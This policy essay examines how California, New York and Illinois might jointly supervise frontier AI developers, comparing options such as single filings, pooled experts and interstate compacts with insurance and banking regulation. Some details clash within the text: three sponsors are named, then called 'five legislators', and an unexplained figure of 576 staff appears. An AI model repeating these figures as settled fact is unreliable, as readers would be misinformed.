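The bulletin reached about half the states in 16 months, which is quick for state government. But it was easy to adopt because, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* points out, it is neither a model law nor a regulation. A commissioner could issue it without asking the legislature. Mondaq also saw little sign that states were enforcing it.

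The three frontier AI laws took less time. About nine months passed between the governors' signatures on California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and legislators copied each other's text without a joint organization. A joint body would help much less with writing similar laws than with the work that follows, such as reading reports and questioning companies.

### What a joint arrangement for AI could contain

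California, New York and Illinois do not appear to have any shared staff, joint office or formal agreement for supervising frontier developers. They could start with small steps that need little or no new law.

| Arrangement | What it would mean for developers | Would states need new laws? |
|---|---|---|
| One filing | One incident form, which a shared portal sends to every state that requires it | Probably not |
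| Pooled experts | The same specialists advise all three states | Not for lending staff; probably for a joint office with its own fees |
| Mutual recognition | A report that satisfies one state counts in the others | Yes |
| Lead examiner | One state examines the developer for all of them | Yes |
| Interstate compact | A joint commission makes binding rules | Yes, and perhaps approval by Congress |

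A single filing would be the easiest joint step, because the three laws require nearly the same facts. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) complains that small differences between states create friction, and a single filing would partly address that. The agencies could also write a common handbook for their staff. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, lists several choices California still has to make, including how detailed a safety framework should be, and the three states have little reason to decide that separately.

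Sharing experts would probably help states most, because few people have the necessary skills. A nonprofit owned by the states could pay more than the civil service does, but it would need safeguards against influence from developers, who would presumably fund it.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* uses the term "interoperability provisions" for clauses that now accept only equivalent federal rules. Legislators could establish mutual recognition by extending these clauses to other states' rules. They would probably want something like accreditation first, because New York has little reason to accept California's review of a risk summary if nobody at the California agency is qualified to review one.

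California would be the obvious lead state for developers based there, but it has no examinations to lead yet, because none of the three laws gives a state agency the power to examine a developer as Iowa examines an insurer. Illinois's audits come closest, and officials in the other two states will be able to read the public versions.

### Compacts

An interstate compact is a contract between states that their legislatures pass as law. The Constitution requires Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has long held that this applies only to compacts that could encroach on federal power. A compact to share forms and staff would probably be valid without consent, but one that let a commission shut down AI models used nationwide would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Congressional approval would turn the compact into federal law, which would protect it from most Commerce Clause challenges.

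Insurance has its own compact, whose commission approves life insurance policies and similar products for most states. The commission is small and covers its own costs. The Insurance Compact's *2026 Budget* shows about $1.6 million in filing fees in 2024 and a projected $2.9 million in 2025. In its *Draft 2026 Annual Budget Request* (2025), the compact's office asked for two more employees, one of them an actuary. They would cost $167,105, most of which new revenue would cover.

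The compact also shows how slow and incomplete this route can be. The NAIC approved the idea in 2002, and the commission took its first filings in 2007. California and New York never joined. In 2020, Colorado's supreme court held that the commission could not override a Colorado statute. The statute let life insurers refuse to pay for a suicide only in a policy's first year, while the compact's standard allowed two years. The court ruled this way partly because Congress had not approved the compact. A commission on frontier AI could face the same objection if it contradicted a member state's law.

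No state appears to have passed a compact for frontier AI. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" more loosely, to mean strong federal standards that preserve state authority.

### Cooperation already under way

The most practical proposal so far is for New York to send confidential AI safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) already works with other financial regulators, but the emergency management agencies in California and Illinois may need special access to the platform.

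State bank regulators do more than share documents. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), has built a shared examination system and a multistate licensing agreement for money services businesses. It also owns and runs a nationwide licensing registry on the states' behalf, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In 2020, states began offering a single joint examination to payment companies operating in at least 40 states. The small number of companies that qualified, about 78, makes this a closer precedent for AI than insurance is.

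Legislators cooperate more visibly than agencies do. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three frontier laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked developers to slow down together until safety research catches up (the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). They proposed that developers negotiate an agreement that outsiders would verify. In their letter, they wrote that such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

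The five legislators' letter creates no joint role for their states, but the plan may need one. Competitors who agree to delay products risk violating federal antitrust law, and AI developers lack the partial exemption that insurers have under the McCarran–Ferguson Act. Courts protect some private agreements that carry out a clear state policy under active state supervision, but a letter from legislators provides neither.

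Attorneys general have the most experience of working together, and they don't need a compact to do it. In 2022, for example, Oregon and Nebraska led an investigation of Google's location tracking that ended in a $391.5 million settlement with 40 states. A few offices do most of the work in such cases, much as a lead state does in supervising insurers. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce AI laws and investigate harms. California would therefore have an obvious partner for an investigation like the one into OpenAI.

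On frontier AI, though, their cooperation has mostly consisted of letters. The Spokesman-Review reported that 36 attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in November 2025. A group of 26, including those of California, New York and Illinois, wrote to Congress in September 2026. They asked for expert-led federal safety testing, public findings after incidents, and authority for states to enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

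The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah also formed an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2025. A Microsoft manager told MeriTalk SLG that it would help to "understand and mitigate unintended consequences." Officials can learn a lot from the companies, but the task force is poorly suited to planning an investigation of OpenAI because OpenAI is a member.

### Where the comparison fails

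An insurer needs a license in every state where it sells ordinary policies. If it refuses to show examiners its records, a state can stop it from selling new policies there, so examiners rarely have to go to court for documents. Frontier developers need no such license. New York's requirement to keep a disclosure statement on file comes closest, but the law doesn't clearly let the Department of Financial Services refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. Without that kind of power, a joint team of examiners would still depend largely on what developers chose to show them.

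There are also roughly 6,000 insurers in the United States and only about six large frontier developers. The NAIC's 2026 budget averages about $31,000 per insurer, and its filing fees are capped, so it can risk displeasing any one company. A joint AI office, like New York's, would depend on a handful of companies for its funding. With so few developers, though, three states can divide the work between them without an organization of 576 people.

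Hundreds of insurers have failed, which gives regulators evidence for setting capital levels. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, and no formula for deciding when a state should take control of a model. A guaranty fund would also be hard to copy. If one of six developers caused $10 billion in damage, the other five would owe $2 billion each, and they might be running models with the same fault.

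Insurance examinations are also too infrequent for AI. A developer that released four major models a year would release 20 between examinations five years apart. States would have to examine developers almost continuously, as federal regulators do with the largest banks.

Every state has an insurance regulator, but only three have passed broad frontier laws. A joint system would at first be an agreement among those three, California, New York and Illinois, whose agencies have different powers and kinds of staff. Other states could join without writing a full law of their own, perhaps by helping to pay for the experts in return for access to their findings. But they would need a secure way to receive confidential reports, and developers would probably object to each new recipient.
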